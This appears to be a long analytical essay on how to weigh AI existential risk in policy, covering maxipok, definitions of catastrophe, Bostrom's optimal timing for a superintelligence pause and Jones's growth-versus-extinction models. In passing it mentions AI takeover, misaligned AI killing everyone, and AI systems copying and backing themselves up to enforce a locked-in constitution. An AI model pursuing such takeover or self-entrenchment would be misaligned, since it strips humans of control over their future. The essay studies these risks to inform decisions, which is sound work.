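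The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that the best things may be vastly better than everything else. If the best use of energy and matter produces over a thousand times as much value as other likely uses, then a future that misses it is almost worthless by comparison, however pleasant it is. There is little evidence on this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there is some indication that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best things are that much better.

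Their stronger objection applies even if the best things are a thousand times better. Different groups may end up controlling different parts of the universe. If groups that use their resources in the best way hold a third of the territory, the future has about a third of its possible value. A policy that raised their share to 40 percent would improve the future without making any catastrophe less likely. But this assumes fairly few groups. As one commenter on the paper pointed out, if vast numbers of groups divide the universe, the good and bad territories average out, and most surviving futures have similar total value. Avoiding extinction before the division would then be most important again.

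Uncertainty also makes Dichotomy harder to defend. Someone who thinks it has an even chance of being true, and expects a smooth spread of outcomes if it is false, must put substantial probability on futures of middling value. But if the best futures are far better when Dichotomy is true, that possibility dominates the average. MacAskill and Assadi object that an analyst who lets a view dominate because it has higher stakes must then give even more weight to a less likely view with still higher stakes, and so on without end.

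### Could anything except catastrophe last?

An analyst might drop Dichotomy and defend maxipok by arguing that only catastrophes have lasting effects. The consequences of wars and dictatorships may fade over thousands of years, while extinction is permanent. Owen Cotton-Barratt explains the rule this way in *Beyond Maxipok*. He writes that people usually can't predict the effects of their actions beyond a foresight horizon, perhaps a thousand years off or much nearer. Avoiding catastrophe is an exception because humanity can't recover from one.

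MacAskill and Assadi answer that outcomes other than extinction could also be permanent. They use the term lock-in for civilisation entering a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. It could happen through AI if a government gave advanced AI systems the task of enforcing a constitution, since the systems could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check later versions against the originals. It could also happen through space settlement, because the distances between stars may make a star system much easier to defend than to attack, and whoever settled it first could then keep it indefinitely. Even short-lived power can be enough to start the process. A dictator who is secure for ten years might use them to gain twenty more, and develop advanced AI within that time.

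They also point out that the idea that everything else fades supports preventing the extinction of civilisation that began with humans, which is a narrower rule than maxipok. A civilisation of AI systems that had killed everyone would still have begun with humans, so anyone who relied on this defence would no longer have much reason to prioritise preventing an AI takeover.

MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges" instead of following maxipok. Grand challenges are events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 percent. Their examples include the rights of digital beings and the institutions in place when advanced AI arrives. On this approach, if survival is already likely, a policy that makes every surviving future 0.1 percent better is worth about as much as one that reduces existential risk by 0.1 percentage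 points.

### Is a bad lock-in already a catastrophe?

Cotton-Barratt defended maxipok in an online discussion of the paper, in replies that appear in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He objected that calling maxipok false is a "type error", because a rule of thumb can only be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might use. MacAskill and Assadi had tested a much stricter claim, that in the highest-stakes decisions any action near the best overall must also come close to the best at reducing existential risk. They suggest, for instance, that an action with 90 percent of the greatest possible overall impact would need 88 percent of the greatest possible existential impact. Cotton-Barratt argued that a single counterexample can refute this claim without giving anyone a practical way to find better actions.

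This is a fair defence of maxipok as advice to someone choosing a career or a charity, but it is less help to a modeller. A person can set aside a rule of thumb when a case looks odd, but software applies a value node to every policy. A modeller who already has rough figures for K also has little reason to ignore them.

Cotton-Barratt's other reply is empirical. He thinks most lock-ins that would predictably keep humanity from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10 percent of the value it could otherwise have had. If so, those lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, and following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. In *Beyond Maxipok* he gives a reason to expect few futures between these catastrophes and the best outcomes. A great future takes many correct decisions, which are very unlikely to happen by chance, so a civilisation that reaches one probably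 has a systematically good way of making decisions, which would lead it to get nearly everything right.

If he is right about real lock-ins, the rule will usually work. But it still fails in the world government case, where the lock-in loses only 5 percent of the value. If any permanent loss of 5 percent or more counted as a catastrophe, maxipok would correctly reject the world government, which makes such a loss certain. Now suppose that the terrorists have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected value is 0.95 with a world government and 0.50 without it. The revised rule still rejects the world government, because it treats a 5 percent loss as being as bad as extinction. This mistake is very large, while the original rule's mistake was small.

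One could instead call an outcome a catastrophe whenever avoiding it would raise expected value. The rule would then always be right, but only because it would mean the same thing as maximising expected value. The analyst would have to value every outcome before knowing which ones to count as catastrophes, so the rule would lose the simplicity that made it attractive. Cotton-Barratt's reply therefore works best as a prediction that middling lock-ins will be rare. He doesn't rely on maxipok alone, and also wants to improve the chances of "good reflective governance", meaning a world whose ways of making decisions are good enough to lead it eventually to a great future.

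### Where to draw the line

Any yes/no value node needs a definition of catastrophe, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes several. A definition based on extinction is relatively clear, but it excludes a nuclear war that leaves the survivors at subsistence level forever, or an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the world. A broader definition covers events that destroy a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, relative to the loss from immediate extinction. Greaves says the size of this fraction is somewhat vague or arbitrary. She suggests 90 percent, but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable.

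The choice between those two figures can reverse a policy recommendation. Suppose a government can either let several companies compete to build superintelligent AI or concentrate development in one state project. In this invented example, competition has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and a 2 percent chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship. The state project has a 4 percent chance of causing extinction and a 15 percent chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship. A future under the dictatorship is worth 40 percent as much as a good future.

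| What counts as a catastrophe | Competing companies | State project | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 10% | 4% | State project |
| Losing over 90% of the future's value | 10% | 4% | State project |
| Losing over 50% of the future's value | 12% | 19% | Competing companies |

With a good future scored as 100, competition has an expected value of 88.8 and the state project 87.0, so the 50 percent definition happens to lead to the better policy here. If life under the dictatorship were worth 52 percent of a good future instead of 40, the dictatorship would no longer count as a catastrophe under that definition, and the recommendation would switch to the state project. Competition would still have the slightly higher expected value, by 89.0 to 88.8. The recommendation would switch because this small improvement in the dictatorship moves the yes/no node from scoring it as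 equal to extinction to scoring it as perfectly acceptable, while the graded scores change only a little.

Several writers define existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, a definition that can fail in a less obvious way. Greaves notes that if potential means the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of falling destroys none of it. She argues that analysts should account for how likely each future is, which makes a definition based on potential equivalent to one based on expected value.

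Published models of AI risk differ on what counts as a catastrophe. Gan counts any irreversible loss of human control over AI as one, while Barrett and Baum assume that losing control isn't a catastrophe in itself. A policy could therefore look dangerous in one model and safe in the other, even if both predicted the same events.

A yes/no node also doesn't count any harm that falls short of its threshold. For example, one policy might carry a 1 percent risk of extinction and no other danger, while another carries a 0.9 percent risk of extinction plus a 30 percent chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 4 billion people, after which civilisation recovers. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 80 million under the first policy and almost 1.3 billion under the second. Yet the second policy scores better on a node that counts only extinction. Very few governments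 would agree with that ranking, though someone who gives the far future full weight might, if they were sure that civilisation would recover.

Modellers can also go wrong by including too few causes of catastrophe. Bostrom's argument covers existential risk from every source. If the node counts only AI catastrophe, the optimal policy is never to launch.

### When the rule is good enough

Maxipok is still much easier to use than a full valuation. An analyst doesn't have to assign a value to a cured disease or an extra decade of life, or choose a discount rate. These choices are hard to defend in public, and disagreement about any of them can stall an analysis before anyone has looked at the risks.

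The analyst can also check whether the shortcut is safe without doing the full valuation, by calculating how much less valuable success would have to be under the safer policy for the riskier one to be better. In the three-option example, the pause gives a 94.4 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the year of safety research gives 90.8 percent, so the pause is better unless it makes success at least 3.8 percent less valuable. An analyst who thinks ten years of avoidable deaths might matter that much can't rely on maxipok and has to estimate the loss.

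When policies differ greatly in risk, the check is easy to pass. In Gan's main scenario, doing safety research first reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Full speed would have the higher expected value only if the slower route made the future more than 73 percent less valuable. Gan reports a loss of 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, which is far too small to matter to anyone who expects civilisation to last for centuries and doesn't discount the future heavily.

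The rule may also make agreement easier. Another commenter on MacAskill and Assadi's paper thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

Maxipok doesn't help anyone estimate the probabilities it depends on. *Against Maxipok* is a summary of the paper by its publisher, the research group Forethought. One reader of the summary objected that nobody knows whether slowing AI down reduces existential risk, or whether it is safer to press on and try to solve alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. Maximising expected value is just as exposed to this uncertainty, because it requires the same probabilities as well as values for the outcomes.

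## Does a pause help or harm people alive today?

The argument in *Astronomical Waste* for accepting long delays depends on people who don't exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which leaves those people out. He looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most life, adjusted in later versions for how good that life is. On his assumptions, a pause of many years helps them only if the AI is very dangerous at first and becomes safer at a moderate pace. In most other cases, they do better with no pause or with one lasting months or a few years.

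Bostrom rejects the common comparison between launching superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but about 170,000 people already die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can have a risky operation now, hope that a better surgeon comes along, or leave the disease untreated.

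### Now or never

The simplest version of the model allows only two choices, launching at once or never launching. As in the example of the five-year pause, the average person has 40 years left without the AI and 1,400 after a successful launch, and a failed launch kills everyone. If x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

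To generalise this, let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of a year of life before and after. A person can expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years without the AI and q1/m1 with it, so the risk cutoff is

1 − q0·m1 / (q1·m0).

If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life also became twice as good, and to 93 percent if life became ten times as good.

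When one reader treated 97 percent as an acceptable level of risk, Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that life expectancy rises at risks up to that level, and that it ignores many other important factors. But his table captions call these cutoffs "acceptable AI-risk", which makes the mistake easy to make.

The cutoff is so high mainly because it compares launching only with never launching. Suppose the transition risk is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year. Launching now gives each person 700 expected years, compared with 40 if AI is never launched. Waiting 9.4 years gives about 910, because the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent by then. Launching now can therefore be far better than never launching and still give people about two centuries less expected life than a pause would.

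The next table shows the best wait for three levels of initial risk, with no discounting and no change in the quality of life.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now |
| 0.1% | Now | Now | 17 years |
| 1% | Now | Now | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
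| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The 31-year figure comes from Bostrom's formula. His published table lists 14 years instead, apparently by mistake, since 14 years is the correct figure for an initial risk of 80 percent. Waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate pace, because very slow research achieves little within people's lifetimes and very fast research finishes soon.

### Discounting and a better life

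People may care less about their distant future than about the next few years, and life after the launch may be better as well as longer. The launch-date formula covers both possibilities. With a pure discount rate ρ, the value of a successful launch falls by h = m0 + ρ for each year of delay, and a year of life before the launch is worth k = (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ) of that value. The risk cutoff becomes

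p* = [m0 + ρ − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)] / (m0 + ρ + r),

where r is again the rate of safety progress.

For the AI whose 20 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best policy without discounting was to wait 8 months, until the risk fell to the cutoff of 18.6 percent. A discount rate of 3 percent lowers the cutoff to 15.1 percent and lengthens the wait to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cutoff rises to 24.7 percent. Today's 20 percent risk is already below that, so the best policy is to launch at once.

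Discounting first lengthens the wait because it reduces what people could gain from a successful launch relative to what they could lose in a failed one. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 1,400 years they could expect after a successful launch are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years they could expect without a launch are worth about 18. If the AI never became safer, the highest risk worth taking would drop from 97 to 44 percent.

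But discounting also makes people impatient for a better life. This impatience has no effect when q0 and q1 are equal, because a year before the launch is then as good as a year after it, and ρ cancels out of the numerator but stays in the denominator. When life becomes twice as good after the launch, ρ/2 stays in the numerator. Adding ρ/2 to the numerator and ρ to the denominator moves the fraction towards one half, so discounting raises the cutoff from its undiscounted value of about 19 percent.

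The waits below are for a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Pure discount rate | Life equally good after launch | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Discounting switches from delaying the launch to bringing it forward when q1/q0 passes 1 + (m0 − m1)/r. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, this happens once life after the launch is 23 percent better than before, and with progress of 1 percent a year, once it is about 3.4 times as good. Knowing that an analyst discounts the future therefore isn't enough to predict whether they will favour a longer or a shorter pause.

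The prospect of a better life after the launch justifies launching sooner only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, the cutoff at 3 percent discounting would be 34 percent, and someone facing a 50 percent risk should still wait 3.6 years. The better life would be after the launch, the more it matters to survive to enjoy it, and a safer launch improves the chances of that, as an earlier one does.

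### When extra years are worth less

All of these calculations treat 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. Few people would toss a coin that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, so Bostrom tries making each extra year worth slightly less than the one before. In his main version, the value of x years is proportional to x raised to the power 0.74, a figure based on health economics studies that typically found powers between 0.65 and 0.85. Doubling a person's remaining life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so they should take the gamble only if the chance of winning is at least 60 percent.

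This change has a modest effect. With 3 percent discounting and life twice as good after the launch, the best wait rises from zero to 1.1 years at an initial risk of 20 percent, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years at 50 percent. Even in the now-or-never choice without discounting, the risk cutoff falls only from 97 to 93 percent, because 1,400 years of life are still worth about 14 times as much as 40. The extrapolation is the weak point, because nobody has ever had to value a thousandth year of life.

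The function is also infinitely steep at zero remaining years, so it makes the first few days of certain life extremely valuable. As an odd side effect, when a 20 percent risk falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the best policy is to wait three days and then launch.

### The old, the young and the worst off

An average life expectancy of 40 years covers people with very different amounts of time left. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, someone with a life expectancy of 10 years, and a constant death rate to match, has a risk cutoff of 48 percent, while someone with a life expectancy of 60 years has a cutoff of 13 percent. If the AI's risk is 20 percent today, the first person should want it launched now and the second should want to wait four years. If the risk is 50 percent, the first should want to wait four months and the second almost 13 years.

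Many policy analysts give extra weight to gains for the worst off, an approach known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or sick can't wait for a safer one. He adds that average remaining life expectancy is somewhat lower in poor countries than in rich ones, even though their populations are younger.

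The conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. Counting people with few years left as badly off gives the old extra weight and favours an earlier launch, while counting people who have lived few years so far gives the young extra weight and favours waiting. Bostrom tests the second view by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim, and suggests that total lifespan is a better measure.

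On the view most favourable to a pause, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that age adds little. A 30-year-old then has at most 40 valuable years to gain from longer life, and an early launch puts those same years at risk. Bostrom answers that long life looks unattractive today because old age brings illness and loneliness, which the AI is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but weak evidence about whether they would want another thousand years.

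### Pausing after the AI is ready

Bostrom next drops the assumption of steady safety progress. He divides the time before launch into a first phase, which lasts until developers have an AI they could deploy, and a second, in which they hold it back. He expects safety research to advance fastest early in the second phase, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with the work, and to slow later as they run out of easy problems.

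In one of his scenarios, the AI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. After the AI is built, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for 0.3 years, 25 percent for one year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The first 1.3 years of a pause remove almost half of the risk that remains when the AI is built, and the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. If launching the AI today would carry a 50 percent chance of extinction, the best pause therefore lasts 1.3 years and ends with a launch at about 20 percent risk. If the chance today is 20 percent, the best pause is about nine months.

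The advice becomes more radical if the government can also speed up development. With a 20 percent initial risk, the best policy is to skip the first phase and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch happens 4.5 years earlier than it would without the speedup, and the risk at launch is 10.5 percent instead of 9.4 percent. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It doesn't apply to the most dangerous systems, and at an initial risk of 95 percent he would use all five years of the first phase and then pause for another five.

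People who want to minimise the probability of catastrophe can accept only the advice to slow down late, when there is more to learn. The AI Futures Project also wants this. But hurrying beforehand adds about one percentage point of extinction risk in this example, and only someone who counts the benefits lost to delay has a reason to accept that. The model may also understate the risk of hurrying, because the only harm it includes from a faster first phase is lost time for safety research. It leaves out careless work by rival developers and the lack of time for governments to prepare.

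### Safety tests

If researchers can test the AI, they can choose a policy for launching or waiting after each result instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's version, the risk when the AI first becomes available is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time their work cuts the risk by another 20 percent, and the AI fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

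Even a crude test like this is informative. If researchers tested the AI before doing any more safety work, a pass would lower their risk estimate from 50 percent, the average of the seven possible risks, to about 20 percent, and a fail would raise it to about 80 percent.

In one scenario, the AI is five years away and safety improves by 10 percent a year in the meantime. Without tests, the best fixed pause is 1.5 years. With tests, the expected pause ranges from about five months for the safest kind of AI to 5.6 years for the most dangerous kind. Testing doubles the average pause to three years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent.

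Tests don't always make the launch safer. If the AI is ready today and the risk falls by 10 percent a year in the slower middle part of the pause, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Under Bostrom's expected-value objective, this is an improvement because people get the benefits about two years sooner. An analyst who counted only the risk of catastrophe would use the same test results to choose a different policy. Bostrom acknowledges that tests are also worthless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

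### How a pause could go wrong

The models so far assume that the government can pick any date and keep to it. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several would make catastrophe more likely. Development could move to less careful companies or states, or into military projects exempt from the pause. Computing power and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly once the pause ends. If a pause came too early and people decided it had been pointless, they might refuse a later one that mattered more.

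A catastrophe-probability objective can miss most of the harm from other entries on the list. Safety rules could turn into paperwork that slows useful products without reducing any danger. A pause could cause a recession. It could also become permanent, and an analyst who scores only AI catastrophe would count that as a perfect result.

A pause benefits people alive today only if the chance that it becomes permanent is small enough. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the planned wait of 9.4 years adds about 210 years to each person's life expectancy, and a 24 percent chance that the pause never ends would cancel that gain. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the planned wait of 8 months adds less than one year, and a one in a thousand chance that the pause never ends would more than cancel it. So for moderately risky AI, doubts about how governments would run a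 pause can easily matter more than the formula for the launch date.

A pause could last forever without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The decision-makers are probably neither very old nor very sick, so waiting suits them. By the time they grow old, a new group with the same preference may have replaced them.

The likelihood of such problems depends on who pauses. A company with a lead over its rivals can use that lead to work on safety, but its pause ends when a competitor catches up, and current leads last only months. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of militarisation and bureaucracy. An international ban with inspections could close the military loophole, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue. It is therefore the most likely of the three to become permanent, and enforcing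 it might require dangerous powers. Bostrom thinks a short, agreed halt to large training runs in the United States and China might avoid some of these problems.

### Objections to the objective

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent. He objects that the paper counts only people alive today, and that it counts their well-being but ignores most of what they want. He expects that an average person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in the model at a risk of 95 percent, but this is true only if safety never improves. With safety progress of just 0.1 percent a year, the best policy in the model is to wait 17 years.

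The person-affecting view requires a model to count only the interests of existing people, but it doesn't require the model to count only their life-years. Many people now alive want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue after them. An analyst could include these interests without giving any weight to those of people not yet born. One critic of the paper imagines that everyone becomes infertile but lives happily to the end. He expects almost any politician to call that a catastrophe, yet there is no loss in a model that counts only the life-years of existing people.

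Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for others. People may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake or an earlier one for their grandparents', and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. He said the wish that the world should not end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had left for another time.

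People with even a modest concern for the future could accept a much longer pause. Suppose they would give up a tenth of their own expected years to make humanity's survival more likely. If the transition risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they could wait almost 11 years instead of 8 months, which would lower the risk at launch from 18.6 percent to 6.4 percent.

How much people care about future generations is in dispute. Bostrom argues that governments act more as if they served their current citizens than everyone who might ever live, since they spend much more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or climate change and leave large debts behind. One commenter added a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad. The critics answer that caring less about future people is different from not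 caring at all. Their argument is stronger, because the paper's result depends on giving no weight to humanity's survival after today's people are gone, and this evidence doesn't show that people give it no weight.

Under the now-or-never model, any generation with good enough odds may gamble humanity's existence on a chance of immortality, whatever its descendants would lose. But the critic who imagined universal infertility goes too far in arguing that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to take that gamble on a tiny chance. The now-or-never model requires at least a 3 percent chance of success, and people who expect the odds to improve should often wait even when the chance is higher.

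Another objection is that life expectancy ignores how gains and losses are distributed among people. A gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives 1,400 years gives the same life expectancy as a plan that kills 97 percent of people for certain and gives the rest 1,400 years each. A reader who pointed this out thought most people would find the plan horrific, and that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should consider the gamble worse, because the plan leaves survivors who can have children. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that the plan leads to far more unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but neither is part of the life-expectancy calculation, so by making them Bostrom concedes that the calculation can't settle the matter.

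Haggstrom also finds it shocking that the paper never mentions consent. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. His objection concerns who decides, so it would stand even if the model's objective and estimates were right. Replying to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that patients make the final decision about their own surgery but still benefit from an analysis of the risks.

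Haggstrom calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring the person-affecting view a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions if they upset anyone. Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that the view is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible position. He does state this restriction near the beginning of the paper and again at the start of its conclusions, and he denies that the analysis by itself supports any particular policy.

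### Objections to the estimates

Several readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, but raising it has little effect on the best time to launch. With an unlimited lifespan after the launch and no discounting, the best wait for an AI whose 20 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year shortens from 8 months to 5, and for one that starts at 50 percent, from 9.4 years to 9.1. These results contradict one reader's claim that a million or a billion years would have made it best to launch immediately in all but extreme cases. Lowering the figure makes much more difference. If people could expect only 100 years after a successful launch, the best wait at 20 percent initial risk would be more than 5 years, and if they could expect 60, it would be almost 11.

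The average may also hide unequal access to the treatment. If one person in ten received 1,400 years and the other nine kept their 40, those nine would gain no lifespan from a launch that could kill them. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the best wait at 20 percent initial risk would rise from 8 months to 2.8 years.

Some outcomes could be worse than death. One commenter worried that a few powerful people might align the AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model leaves out such outcomes because it assumes that a failed launch kills everyone. If each year of servitude were as bad as a year of ordinary life is good, a 5 percent chance of 1,400 such years would cancel out a 5 percent chance of 1,400 good ones. Bostrom mentions that the model also errs in the other direction, since a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. People could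 therefore tolerate a higher probability of misalignment than of extinction.

Other critics objected that superintelligence isn't the only way to live longer. Ordinary medical research might slow ageing, and cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death, might allow doctors to revive them later. If medicine halved the death rate before the launch, the best wait at 20 percent initial risk would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years. Bostrom agrees in principle, and calculates that if age-related decline slowed by 90 percent within five years, people could wait 50 years for safer AI at a smaller risk of dying than they now face in ten years. But he thinks progress on ageing has been slow, and notes that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He models the effect of lower death rates but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Someone who expects a breakthrough in slowing ageing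 within a couple of decades should therefore favour a longer pause than his main results suggest, even if they care only about people alive today.

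## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Bostrom's calculations measure the benefits of AI mainly in years of life. Economists more often measure them in consumption, the goods and services people use each year, and ask how much danger a rise in consumption would justify. Jones addresses this question with two small models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) and its journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Both models use expected value as the objective and treat catastrophe as human extinction.

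### Running the AI until life is worth too much

In the first model, a planner decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and the AI carries an extinction hazard of δ a year. Jones simplifies by making all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability exp(−δT), and each survivor then consumes c = c0 · exp(gT) every year forever. Death has a utility of zero, so the planner maximises

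exp(−δT) · u(c),

where u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c.

Suppose the planner considers running the AI for one more year. The extra danger costs δ · u(c), and the extra growth is worth g · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Dividing both by c · u′(c) gives the rule: keep going as long as v(c) is below g/δ, where

v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c)).

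Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. As people get richer, v(c) rises, and the planner switches the AI off when v(c) reaches g/δ.

Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent the United States has averaged for 150 years. With an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility.

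| Risk aversion (γ) | Years the AI runs | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, v(c) is 6 plus the natural logarithm of c. The logarithm has to reach 4, which happens when consumption is 55 times today's level, after 40 years of growth at 10 percent. The planner therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. Jones called this result surprising, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

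If the hazard is 2 percent a year, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner stops at once in all three cases. Stopping at once becomes the best choice when the hazard reaches about 1.7 percent. Jones says he made up both the 1 percent and 2 percent figures, and nobody can measure the hazard well enough to tell them apart.

Under this rule, the best choice also depends on how much a person consumes. With γ at 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1, which is 6 for the average American but only 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much. At a 2 percent hazard, the poorer person would want the AI to run for more than five years, accepting a 10 percent risk of extinction, while the average American would want it shut off immediately. Most of the world's people consume less than the average American, so a planner who used a global average would accept more risk.

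### Why curvature matters

When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today. The first doubling of consumption adds 0.5 to utility, and each later doubling adds half as much as the one before. Utility can never exceed 7, and the average American is already at 6, so even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth, while extinction would eliminate all of that value.

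The same gamble can therefore be good or bad, depending on the utility function. Running the AI for 40 years gives a two-thirds chance of 55 times today's consumption and a one-third chance of extinction, which has zero utility. With log utility, this raises expected utility from 6 to 6.7. With γ at 2, it lowers expected utility from 6 to 4.7. Extra consumption then adds little once people have plenty, so survivors gain less than one unit of utility, which is too little to offset the risk of losing the life they already have.

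### Unlimited consumption and longer lives

Jones's second model asks whether to launch the AI at all. A launch carries a transition risk. If it succeeds, consumption grows at 10 percent a year forever instead of 2 percent, and the yearly death rate may also fall. The risk cutoff is

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare after a successful launch).

At the baseline, 1 percent of people die each year, and the discount rate after allowing for births is also 1 percent. Together they reduce the weight of future welfare by 2 percent a year. When γ is 2, utility falls short of its maximum of 7 by 1/c, and this shortfall shrinks at the rate of economic growth. Welfare per person alive today is then

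- 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325 without AI;
- 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7 with AI.

The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. If AI made consumption unlimited overnight, the second term would fall to zero, welfare would be 350 and the cutoff would be 7.1 percent. A society that expects 2 percent growth anyway will get much of the possible gain without taking the risk.

The cutoff rises far more if AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. Future welfare then loses only 1.5 percent of its weight each year. With 10 percent growth, welfare after a launch rises to 458 and the cutoff rises to 29 percent.

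| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Longer lives account for almost all of the cutoff in the lower rows. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff with γ at 2 would still be about 26 percent.

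Jones explains this by saying that lives saved and lives risked are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds less utility as people get richer. An extra year of life adds a full year's utility, the same amount a person loses for each year that extinction takes away. If AI adds one percentage point to everyone's yearly risk of dying in a catastrophe and medicine removes one point from their risk of dying of disease, their chance of living through the year is unchanged.

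Bostrom's cutoff of 97 percent is far higher than Jones's 29 percent, and much of the difference comes from Bostrom's assumption that AI would lengthen life more. If a successful launch in Jones's model gave people 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, the cutoff with γ at 2 would be about 50 percent. Jones's discount rate accounts for much of the remaining difference, though less discounting can either raise or lower his cutoffs.

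### Growth without AI, and time to make it safer

Both models leave out options that a real government would have. In the first, consumption stops growing when the AI is off, so the planner has to choose between dangerous growth and none. In the second, the planner can't wait for a safer system. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk, and to use calculations like his once that work can't lower it further.

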